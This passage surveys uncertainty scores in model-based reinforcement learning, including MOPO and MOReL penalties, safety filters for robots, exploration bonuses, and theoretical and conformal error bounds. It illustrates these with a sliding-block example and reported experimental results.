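*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses uncertainty to stop imagined rollouts instead of subtracting it from the reward. It computes the maximum pairwise difference between the predictions of four networks. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the imagined agent moves to a state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a negative reward at every step. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts this way, but with a reward of zero.

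The two rules penalize a single uncertain step very differently. Suppose the block holds a steady 1 m/s and earns a reward of 1 per step, with $\gamma=0.99$. Under MOPO's rule with $\lambda=5$, one step at a score of 0.28 reduces the return by 1.4. Under MOReL's rule, with a reward of −1 per step in HALT, it reduces the return by about 200, because the agent loses roughly 100 in future reward and receives roughly −100 instead. Yu, Thomas and colleagues see the milder rule as an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. But whether the policy actually returns depends on the model's predictions during those risky steps, which the score marks as doubtful.

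The penalty weight is hard to choose in advance. In the automated search by Lu and colleagues, the best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39 across datasets, partly because the search also changed the score and its scale. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed weight by training a set of policies, from optimistic to pessimistic, and choosing among them in each state once the agent can act in the real environment.

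### Vetoing an action at run time

A penalty affects only the policy trained with it, whereas a run-time filter can check the actions of any policy or human operator. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a filter for robots with cameras. It extends a filter that does not account for the world model's uncertainty, from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025).

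The filter needs recordings in which someone has labelled the failures, such as a toppled block. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give negative values to latent states that show a failure. Separate networks predict the next latent state, and their Jensen–Rényi divergence is the uncertainty $u$. The filter treats a state as a failure if the classifier recognises one or if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

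$$m(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It then looks ahead with a safety value,

$$V(z,u)=\min\{m(z,u),\;\max_a V(z',u')\},$$

which is the lowest margin the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Training in imagined rollouts produces an approximation of $V$ and a fallback policy that maximises it. At run time, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and substitutes the fallback action if $V$ would be too low. In an extended version, the robot halts if the fallback action is too uncertain as well.

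The block example shows why the filter has to look ahead. Suppose the block is moving at 0.5 m/s, 5 m from a ledge, and the agent can only push it forwards. If it coasts, it stops after 4.5 m. A single push that adds 0.1 m/s sends it over the ledge 23 steps later, and no action after the push can prevent the fall. The filter therefore has to reject the push, even though the next state looks harmless. The same applies if the block is heading for an unfamiliar region instead of a ledge.

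Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, using a world model trained only on safe drives, so uncertainty was the only signal of where the danger zone lay. The filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

In the next task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives results over 1,000 random starts.

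| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With maximum aleatoric score | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| With flow-based density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

Every uncertainty score reduced failures more than the filter for known failures did, but it also led to many more interventions. The variance of the means led to the fewest failures, partly because the robot often ran out of time.

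Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought down the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the older filter and in 8% with the new one. Because every sequence was a known failure, this test doesn't measure how often the new filter would interrupt a safe move.

The filter also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances, so it does not cover sudden ice under the block.

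### Seeking uncertainty, and discarding it

An agent that can still collect data can instead seek out disagreement, so that new data correct the model. But shared bias can mislead exploration too. The five linear members that did not account for the brake agreed at 3 m/s, so the agent would get almost no bonus for going there.

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one disagreement score both to encourage exploration and to filter imagined rollouts. It adds five small networks to DreamerV3, each of which predicts the encoding of the next image, and takes the variance of their predictions as the score. The method adds a multiple of this score to the reward as an exploration bonus. It also counts a step in an imagined rollout as risky if the score is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that depth, and discards the rollout if at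 least 25% of its steps are risky. The averages are kept separately for each depth because disagreement normally rises along a rollout. A single average for all depths gave worse results.

After 100,000 training steps in CARLA, a driving simulator, the agent averaged a reward of 476, compared with 375 for plain DreamerV3. Exploration and filtering each helped alone but helped most when combined. Liu and colleagues also improved on DreamerV3 in all six robot-control tasks and all five Atari games they report, but they chose those tasks and games because DreamerV3 did poorly on them.

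The filter sets its threshold relative to a running average of scores, which limits what it can detect. If scores at each depth followed a normal distribution, about 2% of steps would count as risky however accurate the model was. If the policy drifted into a region where the model predicts poorly, the running average would rise, and the filter would soon accept most of those rollouts.

### Choosing a threshold

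Suppose 1% of steps are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. The rarity of errors lowered average precision in Lu and colleagues' tests for the same reason.

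Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a failure. There are 5.5 false alarms for each correct one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a failure does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless intervention. That is easily true for a robot at the top of a staircase, provided it has a safe fallback. When the agent responds by discarding an imagined rollout, a false alarm wastes only some computation, unless the rollout would have taught the agent something new.

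False alarms matter more when a single alarm ends the whole rollout. If alarms are independent and the false-alarm rate is 5% per step, a rollout lasts 20 steps on average even when every prediction is good. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores would raise that average to about 100 steps, and setting it at the 90th would lower it to ten. This may partly explain why the loosest threshold worked best for Ni and colleagues.

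### How optimisation selects the missed errors

The base-rate calculation assumes that bad steps occur at a fixed rate, but training a policy under a penalty changes that rate. Training steers the policy to states where predicted reward is high and the score is low. Among states with equally low scores, it favours those where the model overestimates the reward. The penalty discourages only errors that raise the score, so an error that the score misses can still make a plan look better.

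Suppose a planner is choosing among 1,000 equally good plans, all with the same low score. The model's predicted return for each plan has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. For ten of the plans, a mistake shared by every ensemble member adds another 3 to the prediction. The shared mistake affects only 1% of the plans, but a planner that picks the highest prediction will choose one of those ten about 97% of the time. A detector tested on random plans would therefore seem far more reliable than it is when the planner chooses the plans.

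The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. Kidambi and colleagues found that, without MOReL's safeguard, real performance on several robots fell after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, which suggests the policy was exploiting the model. Lu and colleagues tested two robots, and on one of them disagreement also ranked errors less well under exploitative policies. In both cases, the policies had trained without a penalty.

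Seo and colleagues' older filter gives a clearer example of selection. Its fallback policy picks the actions with the highest learned safety value, so it also picks actions whose safety the model overestimates. When this filter guarded a policy that imitates safe demonstrations, the failure rate rose from 44% to 51%. The uncertainty-aware filter lowered it to 15%.

MOReL's results also provide some evidence against a large effect. With its safeguard, predicted returns never substantially exceeded real ones. But those predictions include heavy penalties for entering HALT, which could hide overestimates elsewhere. A direct test would compare the model's errors at states a penalised policy visits with its errors at other states that have equally low scores.

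One remedy is to plan for the worst plausible outcome instead of the predicted one. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) defines a set of next-state distributions close to the model's prediction, measured by KL divergence, and excludes those that lead to unfamiliar latent states. An adversary then picks the worst member of this set while the robot picks its best action. An overly optimistic prediction no longer makes a plan look better than it is, provided the set also contains the true outcome. On a real robot arm, a safety filter built this way reduced failures from 44% to 13%. But if the set for the block contained only dry-floor speeds, planning for the worst of them would not prepare the robot for ice.

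Ni and colleagues show that an uncertainty penalty can be seen as a softer form of worst-case planning. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) instead treat the dynamics model as a random variable and train the policy on many plausible models. The policy then gains little from an error that only one model makes, but it can still exploit an error that all the models share.

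### Average return and rare failures

Most published successes with these scores are improvements in average return, which is weak evidence that a score detects rare, dangerous errors. If a policy earns 100 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the 1% that end in a crash, a detector that prevents every crash raises the average only from 99 to 100. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation between MOPO's training runs on at least seven of its twelve datasets, where it was above 5.

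An average over all starting states can hide differences in the cases that matter. In a version of Seo and colleagues' car experiment with an obstacle in the middle, the older filter kept the car safe for 98% of all starting states and the new one for 97%. On 181 difficult starts, where the car was heading for the obstacle, the older filter kept it safe in 63% of cases and the new one in 82%.

Return can also rise while safety falls. Liu and colleagues' agent earned 27% more reward than DreamerV3 in the driving simulator, but its "crash intensity", a measure they do not define, was 25% higher. It also drove 28% farther, so its crash intensity per metre was about the same. The score made the agent better at the task, but there is no clear evidence that it made the driving safer.

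Seo and colleagues tested the difference directly by training a policy for the block-pulling task from recordings, with a Jensen–Rényi penalty on the reward. The policy learned nothing useful without the penalty, but with it succeeded in 36% of attempts and failed in 63%. When the blocks' size, weight and friction varied, it failed in 95%. Adding the run-time filter reduced failures to 26% in the first setting and 36% in the second, although many more attempts ran out of time. They tried only one penalty weight, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

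Estimating the rate of rare failures also takes many trials. A robot that fails on average once in 100 attempts has a 60% chance of completing 50 attempts without a failure. It takes about 300 attempts without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

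## What assumptions turn an uncertainty score into an error bound?

Trials can show how often a robot has failed so far, but a guarantee would limit the model's error in advance, even at untested states. A score computed from data can provide that guarantee only with an added assumption about the dynamics. The tightness of the bound depends mostly on which dynamics that assumption rules out.

### Two blocks with the same data

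Two blocks are identical except that one has a brake that engages above 2 m/s. No recorded speed exceeds 1 m/s, so both blocks produce the same data with the same probability. Anything an engineer computes from those data, such as a network's prediction, an ensemble's disagreement or a density score, is therefore the same for both.

At 3 m/s with no push, the average next speed is 2.70 m/s without the brake and 2.25 m/s with it. Any prediction is off by at least 0.225 m/s for one of the blocks, so a bound that holds for both must be at least that large. If the model predicts 2.70 m/s, the bound must be at least 0.45 m/s, even though that prediction is exactly right for the block without the brake. Letting the bound fail occasionally changes little, because a bound that holds with 95% probability for each block holds for both in at least 90% of datasets.

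In general, let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all dynamics under which the recorded data are equally probable, and $\hat f$ the model. A bound $U(x)$ that holds for every member of $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$U(x)\;\ge\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\lvert\hat f(x)-f(x)\rvert\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sup_{f,g\in\mathcal F}\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert .$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains every function that fits the recordings, the right-hand side is infinite wherever there are no recordings. This includes the gaps between recorded speeds, where an unrestricted function could take any value. The bound becomes useful only if an assumption rules out some of these functions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety, that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

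The guarantees below also assume that the dynamics stay fixed. For example, a bound derived on a dry floor no longer applies once the floor ices over.

### Can a detector at least learn what is unfamiliar?

Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a more modest goal than bounding the error on them, but it also needs assumptions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for practically any score there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than guessing. For example, the block's recorded speeds might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 m/s, with the score being the distance from their mean, 0.5 m/s. If the unfamiliar speeds are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 m/s, their scores have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, so every threshold flags the same share of both. Another score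 might distinguish these two sets of speeds, but it would fail on other distributions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which unfamiliar distributions a detector should find.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a detector can be learned from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration. No algorithm can do this if the pairs are unrestricted, because familiar and foreign data may overlap. Even without overlap, the task is learnable for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and for speeds and camera images that number is effectively infinite.

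Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which learning succeeds. One is that there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, and each has a single detector in the class that is nearly optimal against all the foreign distributions that might accompany it. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a minimum gap between familiar and foreign data also makes OOD detection learnable. If foreign inputs are always more than $\tau$ away from the training support, a detector can use a nearest-neighbour score with threshold $\tau$, accepting every input within $\tau$ of a recorded one and flagging the rest. It never misses a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as recorded inputs fill the training support.

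For the block with $\tau=0.1$ m/s, the range from 0 to 1 m/s can be divided into ten equal cells. A false alarm can occur only if the speed falls in a cell with no recordings. With 400 recordings, the average chance of this is below 1%, however the speeds are distributed. With six variables instead of one, there are a million cells, and guaranteeing the same 1% limit by this calculation takes about 37 million recordings (if distance means the largest difference in any variable).

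Garov and Chaudhuri show that detecting unfamiliar data can be impossible without a minimum gap between it and familiar data, even if the two never overlap and the detector can take any form. They suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks partly because benchmark data have favourable properties, such as a clear gap. Bounding the model's error requires a further assumption about how fast the dynamics can change between inputs.

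### Limiting the slope

Suppose engineers know that the true next state changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input. The corresponding limit for the model is $\hat L$, which they can work out from its weights. Let $x_i$ be the recorded input closest to $x$, $d$ the distance between them, $r_i$ the size of the model's residual at $x_i$, and $w$ the largest possible noise. At $x_i$ the model's error is at most $r_i+w$. Between $x_i$ and $x$ the truth moves by at most $Ld$ and the prediction by at most $\hat Ld$, so

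$$\lvert\hat f(x)-f(x)\rvert\le r_i+w+(L+\hat L)\,d .$$

Suppose a model of the block has a slope of 0.9 and a residual of 0.01 m/s, while the true slope is at most 1 and the noise is at most 0.03 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, with a recording 0.001 m/s away, the error is at most 0.042 m/s. The bound is 0.23 m/s at 1.1 m/s and 3.84 m/s at 3 m/s, where it is larger than the speed itself.

Knowing more about the true slope gives a tighter bound. Suppose the brake takes effect gradually, removing 0.45 m/s for every 1 m/s above 2 m/s, so the true slope falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If engineers know that the true slope always lies between 0.4 and 1, it can differ from the model's slope by at most 0.5, and the bound at 3 m/s falls to 1.04 m/s.

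But the recordings give only a lower limit on $L$, the steepest slope they contain, which is 0.9 for both blocks. Some systems have no finite $L$. If the brake engaged abruptly at 2 m/s, the next speed would jump as the current speed crossed that value. Contact causes similar jumps in robotics, where a small change in foot position can determine whether the foot lands on a step or misses it.

### Gaussian processes and the norm bound

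A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ describes how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Engineers start with a prior mean, which is their best guess at the dynamics, and update it with data to get a posterior mean $\mu_n(x)$ and a variance

$$\sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k_x^\top(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k_x ,$$

where $\mathbf k_x$ holds the kernel's values between $x$ and the recorded inputs, $K$ holds its values among those inputs, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. With a fixed kernel, the recorded outcomes do not appear in this formula. The standard deviation $\sigma_n$ therefore measures how well the recorded inputs cover $x$, on a scale that the kernel sets.

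A theorem turns this measure into an error bound. Vignola and colleagues state a version adapted from a 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan. It assumes Gaussian noise and requires the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean to have a norm of at most $B$, a known number. This norm depends on the kernel, and is large for functions that are steeper or less smooth than the kernel favours. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following then holds at every input and after every round of data:

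$$\lvert\mu_n(x)-f(x)\rvert\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x),\qquad \beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_n+1+\ln(m/\delta)\big)} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of state variables, and $\Gamma_n$ is the most information about the function that any set of observations as large as the one collected so far could provide.

For the block, the kernel $k(v,v')=vv'$ allows only straight lines through the origin. With a prior mean of zero, the dry-floor rule $0.9v$ has a norm of 0.9, so $B=1$ is large enough. After 100 recordings of coasting at speeds between 0 and 1 m/s, $\sigma$ at 3 m/s is 0.0052 m/s and $\beta$ for $\delta=0.05$ is 5.9. The theorem therefore bounds the error at 3 m/s by 0.03 m/s with 95% probability. With the brake, the actual error is 15 times this bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the brake bends the line and so violates the assumption that the rule is a straight line.

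A more flexible kernel avoids this false confidence. The squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-(v-v')^2/2\ell^2)$, allows smooth curves. With $\ell=0.5$ m/s, the recordings provide almost no information about 3 m/s, so $\sigma$ returns to nearly its starting value of 1 m/s. Since $\beta$ is at least 2.8 for any $B$, the bound is above 2.8 m/s. The table compares the four assumptions.

| Assumption about the true dynamics | Error bound at 3 m/s | Does it cover the brake's 0.45 m/s? |
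|---|---|---|
| Slope of at most 1 | 3.84 | Yes |
| Slope between 0.4 and 1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| A straight line through zero, norm at most 1 | 0.03 | No |
| A smooth curve with a known norm bound | above 2.8 | Yes |

The theorem's practical weakness is that someone has to supply $B$. The recordings give a lower limit on the norm, since a function needs a certain norm to fit them, but they can't give an upper limit. Vignola and colleagues allow the prior knowledge to come from a simulator or an earlier dataset, with $B$ bounding the mismatch between that source and reality. If nobody has measured that mismatch throughout the region where the agent will operate, the guarantee depends on a guess for $B$.

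Safe-learning methods use such bounds to plan for every function the bounds allow. In 2018, Koller and colleagues did this with Gaussian processes in model predictive control. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, credit this line of work with rigorous predictions but note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to large datasets. The computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as much computation. This is a major reason researchers use neural ensembles instead.

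### What the theorems behind MOPO and MOReL require

MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty score from the reward, rests on an exact equation for the error in return. Let $V$ be the policy's value function in the real environment. The predicted return minus the real one is $\gamma$ times the discounted sum, over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, of

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}[V(s')],$$

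where $\hat p$ is the model's next-state distribution and $p$ the real one. Nobody can compute $G$, because both $V$ and $p$ are unknown. But if rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $\lvert G\rvert$ is at most that number times the total variation distance between $\hat p$ and $p$.

Yu and colleagues, who introduced MOPO, call a score $u(s,a)$ admissible if it is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. The policy's real return is then at least its penalised return in the model:

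$$\text{real return}\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, $\lambda$ is 99. Suppose the model has the correct noise level, 0.01 m/s, but its mean for the block is off by 0.01 m/s. The total variation distance is then 0.38, which makes the penalty 38 per step. Since no step earns more than 1, the guarantee is true but useless for choosing a policy.

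A stronger assumption gives a far smaller penalty. If the value changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance between states, the distance between the predictions can replace total variation, and $\gamma L_v$ can replace $\lambda$. For a coasting block $L_v$ is 8.3, so the penalty for the same error is only 0.08 per step. Yu and colleagues note that this assumption is generally impossible to verify in offline learning, because doing so would require knowing the real value function.

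Neither version includes a way to obtain an admissible score. Yu and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies one for the proof, and state that their implementation estimates the error by heuristics. Ensemble disagreement is not guaranteed to be admissible either, since in the brake example it was 71 times too small. The theorem requires $u$ to be large enough everywhere because training favours states where $u$ is too low. For any one policy, the inequality needs $u$ to be large enough only on average over the states that policy visits.

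The theorem behind MOReL, which ends imagined rollouts at uncertain states, has a similar requirement. Kidambi and colleagues define a detector that marks a state and action as known only if someone can guarantee that the total variation distance there is at most $\alpha$. A model that happens to be accurate isn't enough. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and the starting distribution is known, the model with its HALT state overstates any policy's return by at most

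$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

This bound has the same form as Janner and colleagues' bound for an unchanged policy and is similarly loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, limiting the overstatement to 10 would require the detector to guarantee that no probability is off by more than about 0.05 percentage points.

A more cautious detector can also weaken the theorem's guarantee. The shortfall from the best possible policy includes a term of up to $2R_{\max}\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ if that policy first meets an unknown state and action at step $T$. At $T=100$ the term is 73. A detector that marks every state and action as unknown would satisfy the definition, but the agent would learn nothing.

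Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, with enough recordings, the learned policy is at least nearly as good as the one that collected them. This result requires every possible transition to have some minimum probability, so that the recordings eventually contain many examples of each. A continuous quantity such as speed never repeats exactly, so counting examples gives no guarantee unless nearby speeds are known to behave alike. These theorems describe an idealised algorithm and don't cover the practical version, which uses a threshold on ensemble disagreement instead.

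### Assuming that the ensemble is calibrated

Recent work on safe learning often assumes a calibrated model, meaning that, with high probability, the error is at most a known multiple of the uncertainty score at every relevant input. This follows from the norm bound for a Gaussian process, but researchers have to assume it or something similar for a neural ensemble.

The safety filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, called UPSi, shows what such an assumption can support. Before each action, the filter looks for a sequence of actions that keeps the system within its safety limits, and changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible. For each future step it needs the reachable set, which contains every state the noise could lead to. UPSi encloses this set in an ellipsoid around the predicted path. In one dimension, the ellipsoid's radius grows as

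$$\rho_{n+1}=\lvert F\rvert\,\rho_n+w+e_n ,$$

where $F$ is the average slope of the networks' predictions, $w$ the largest noise according to the ensemble, and $e_n$ a limit on the error from treating a curved function as straight.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain the true reachable sets if three assumptions hold. The first two apply only within a "certain set" of states and actions, where the networks must never underestimate the noise and the bias of their combined prediction must be negligible. The third is that the dynamics and the noise change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. A state-action pair belongs to the certain set if noise, rather than disagreement among the networks, makes up a large enough share of the ensemble's total variance. The filter keeps its plans inside this set.

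For the flexible ensemble in the earlier example, this share is 0.91 at 0.5 m/s and 0.005 at 3 m/s, so a sensible threshold would exclude 3 m/s. But the five linear members barely disagree at 3 m/s. If they predict the same noise, their share there is also 0.91, and the set includes 3 m/s. With a noise limit of 0.06 m/s (three predicted standard deviations), UPSi would put the next speed between about 2.64 and 2.76 m/s, while the braking block slows to about 2.25 m/s. The proof doesn't cover this case because the bias is not negligible, but the filter cannot detect that. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that the assumption of negligible bias typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. More capacity would let the networks represent a brake, which the linear ones can't, but the recordings would still be missing.

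Frauenknecht and colleagues test the proof and the practical filter separately. In the test of the proof, all 100,000 simulated cart-pole runs stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids, but the test took the noise limit and smoothness constants as known and assumed that the model was operating within the certain set. The filter used for learning on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated drone relied on a simpler calculation, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantees. It still substantially reduced safety violations compared with an earlier ensemble-based filter, and the agents' returns were about as high as without a filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes that the ensemble is accurate within its certain set, and trains its filter to treat leaving that set as a failure.

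Vignola and colleagues keep the Gaussian-process assumptions for their proof but sample possible dynamics instead of searching for the worst case. Their agent draws $M$ functions from the prior and accepts a policy only if its expected total cost stays below a tightened limit under every sampled function. If the norm bound is correct and at least one policy is safe under all the dynamics that the prior allows, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ every policy the agent executes has an acceptable expected cost in the real system, though individual runs can still exceed the limit. A second theorem shows that learning ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Vignola and colleagues note that such restrictions are standard in safe learning, citing Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) as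 an example.

The safety proof requires at least one sampled function to lie within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. With $m$ state variables, this takes

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-m(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

samples, where $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. For $m=4$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 8,900 samples are needed at $B=2$ and about 200 million at $B=3$, even with $\phi$ set to zero. The required $\zeta$ can also be tiny. For episodes of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.01, tightening the cost limit by only 1 requires $\zeta=0.0000005$.

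Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but report that far fewer suffice in practice. They used 30 in their Gaussian-process experiments. The main experiments also sampled every transition separately, as TS1 does, and the theory doesn't cover this kind of sampling. The agent stayed within its cost limit on a pendulum and a cart-pole, while a version that checked only the average prediction exceeded it on both.

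For a real remote-controlled race car, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They call this version an empirical heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". A counterpart to the sampling condition would be that at least one of the five networks is close to the truth everywhere. None of the linear networks in the brake example meets that condition. Starting from 25,000 recorded transitions, the car learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on its initial policy and stayed within its cost limit, while a version that enforced the limit only on the average cost estimate incurred higher costs. These results support checking a plan against every member, but they don't show how large an error all five networks might share.

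## Can calibration on held-out data supply a guarantee?

Error bounds that hold at every state require an assumption about the dynamics, such as a limit on their slope. Split conformal prediction instead assumes that new transitions are like those in the held-out data. Engineers measure the model's errors on the held-out transitions and derive a bound that holds for a chosen share of new ones. The guarantee is an average over transitions like those held out, so it doesn't cover transitions involving a brake that never engaged in the recordings.

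### Turning disagreement into a bound

Engineers first set aside $n$ transitions that they didn't use for training. For each one, they divide the size of the residual by the ensemble's disagreement:

$$r_i=\frac{\lvert s'_i-\bar\mu(x_i)\rvert}{u(x_i)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the state and action, $\bar\mu$ the average prediction and $u$ the standard deviation of the members' predictions. They sort the ratios and take the $k$-th smallest as $q$, with $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of failures they accept. With 99 ratios and 90% coverage, $q$ is the 90th smallest. The bound for a new input $x$ is $q\,u(x)$ on either side of the average prediction.

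The proof requires the new transition to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that every ordering of the 100 transitions is equally likely. The new transition's ratio is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Because the proof uses only ranks, it doesn't depend on the network, the noise or the shape of the dynamics.

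Suppose the five linear members that model the block disagree by about 0.0063 m/s at every speed, as they did at 3 m/s. Their average is correct at the recorded speeds, so the residuals are just noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. The 90th smallest ratio will be about 2.6, which gives a bound of 0.016 m/s. This bound applies to the observed next speed, including noise.

The bound is valid even if disagreement predicts error poorly, but it is then wider. Suppose the error is 0.01 m/s in the easy half of cases and 0.10 m/s in the hard half. The table compares three possible scores, with all values except $q$ in m/s.

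| Score | Disagreement, easy / hard | $q$ | Bound, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the error | 0.005 / 0.05 | 2 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| The same everywhere | 0.02 / 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Reversed | 0.05 / 0.005 | 20 | 1.0 / 0.10 |

All three bounds hold. With the reversed score, however, a planner would avoid the cases that the model predicts best.

### Coverage is an average

Now suppose 9 of the 99 held-out transitions come from a rough patch of floor where the error is 0.10 m/s, and the other 90 have errors of 0.01 m/s. Disagreement is the same everywhere. The bound is then 0.01 m/s. It holds for about 91% of transitions, as intended, but fails for every transition on the rough patch.

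Statisticians call this average "marginal coverage". Conditional coverage would mean 90% coverage for each state and action. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) cites a proof that finite data cannot guarantee conditional coverage unless the bounds are so wide that they include every possible outcome.

They compromise by dividing the inputs into regions and calibrating each one separately. In the example, nine transitions are just enough for the rough patch, because $k$ is then 9 and the bound is the largest of the nine errors, 0.10 m/s. Within each region, coverage still holds only on average. Marques and Berenson define the regions by velocity, action and the camera's view of the ground, not by position, so data from one icy road can help calibrate predictions on another that looks similar. This works only if the calibration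 data include some ice and ice is equally slippery everywhere. The dynamics model needn't have been trained on ice, since calibration would give it a wide bound there. In simulations of a simple vehicle, the method was about as safe as methods that need calibration data from the test environment.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With 99 transitions per set, coverage varies between sets around a mean of 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

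### New policies and changed dynamics

A new policy breaks exchangeability because it visits different states. If it drives the block to 3 m/s and the brake engages, the error is 0.45 m/s, or 27 times the calibrated bound. Recalibrating on data from the new policy restores the guarantee for that policy, but the agent's behaviour changes again if it then plans with the new bound.

Changed dynamics break exchangeability even at familiar states. On ice, at 0.5 m/s with no push, the average residual is 0.045 m/s but the bound stays at 0.016 m/s, so coverage falls from 90% to about 0.2%.

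One repair for unfamiliar inputs is to give more weight to calibration transitions that lie close to the new one. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026), a calibration transition at distance $d$ gets the weight $\rho^{d}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The new transition gets a weight of 1 and, because its error is unknown, an infinite score. After scaling the weights to sum to 1, the planner takes the weighted quantile. Coverage is then at least

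$$1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S^i,S^{\text{test}}),$$

where $\tilde w_i$ are the scaled weights and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and the same distribution with the new score and the $i$-th one swapped. Under exchangeability, swapping changes nothing and the sum is zero.

With 99 calibration speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1 m/s and $\rho=0.1$, the infinite score has a weight of 1.7% for a new speed of 0.5 m/s and 72% for 3 m/s. Once that weight exceeds 10%, the 90% bound is infinite, which is reasonable for a speed that nobody has tested. A $\rho$ closer to 1 would make the bound finite but widen the coverage gap, which nobody can compute without knowing the errors at the new speed. The gaps add up over a trajectory, so a gap of one percentage point per step removes 20 points of coverage over 20 steps.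 Weighting by distance, like a density score, can't account for ice.

Srinivasan and colleagues used these bounds to plan for a simulated car and a quadcopter. Their planner was safer than planners that used a fixed error bound or no bound, especially outside the training data.

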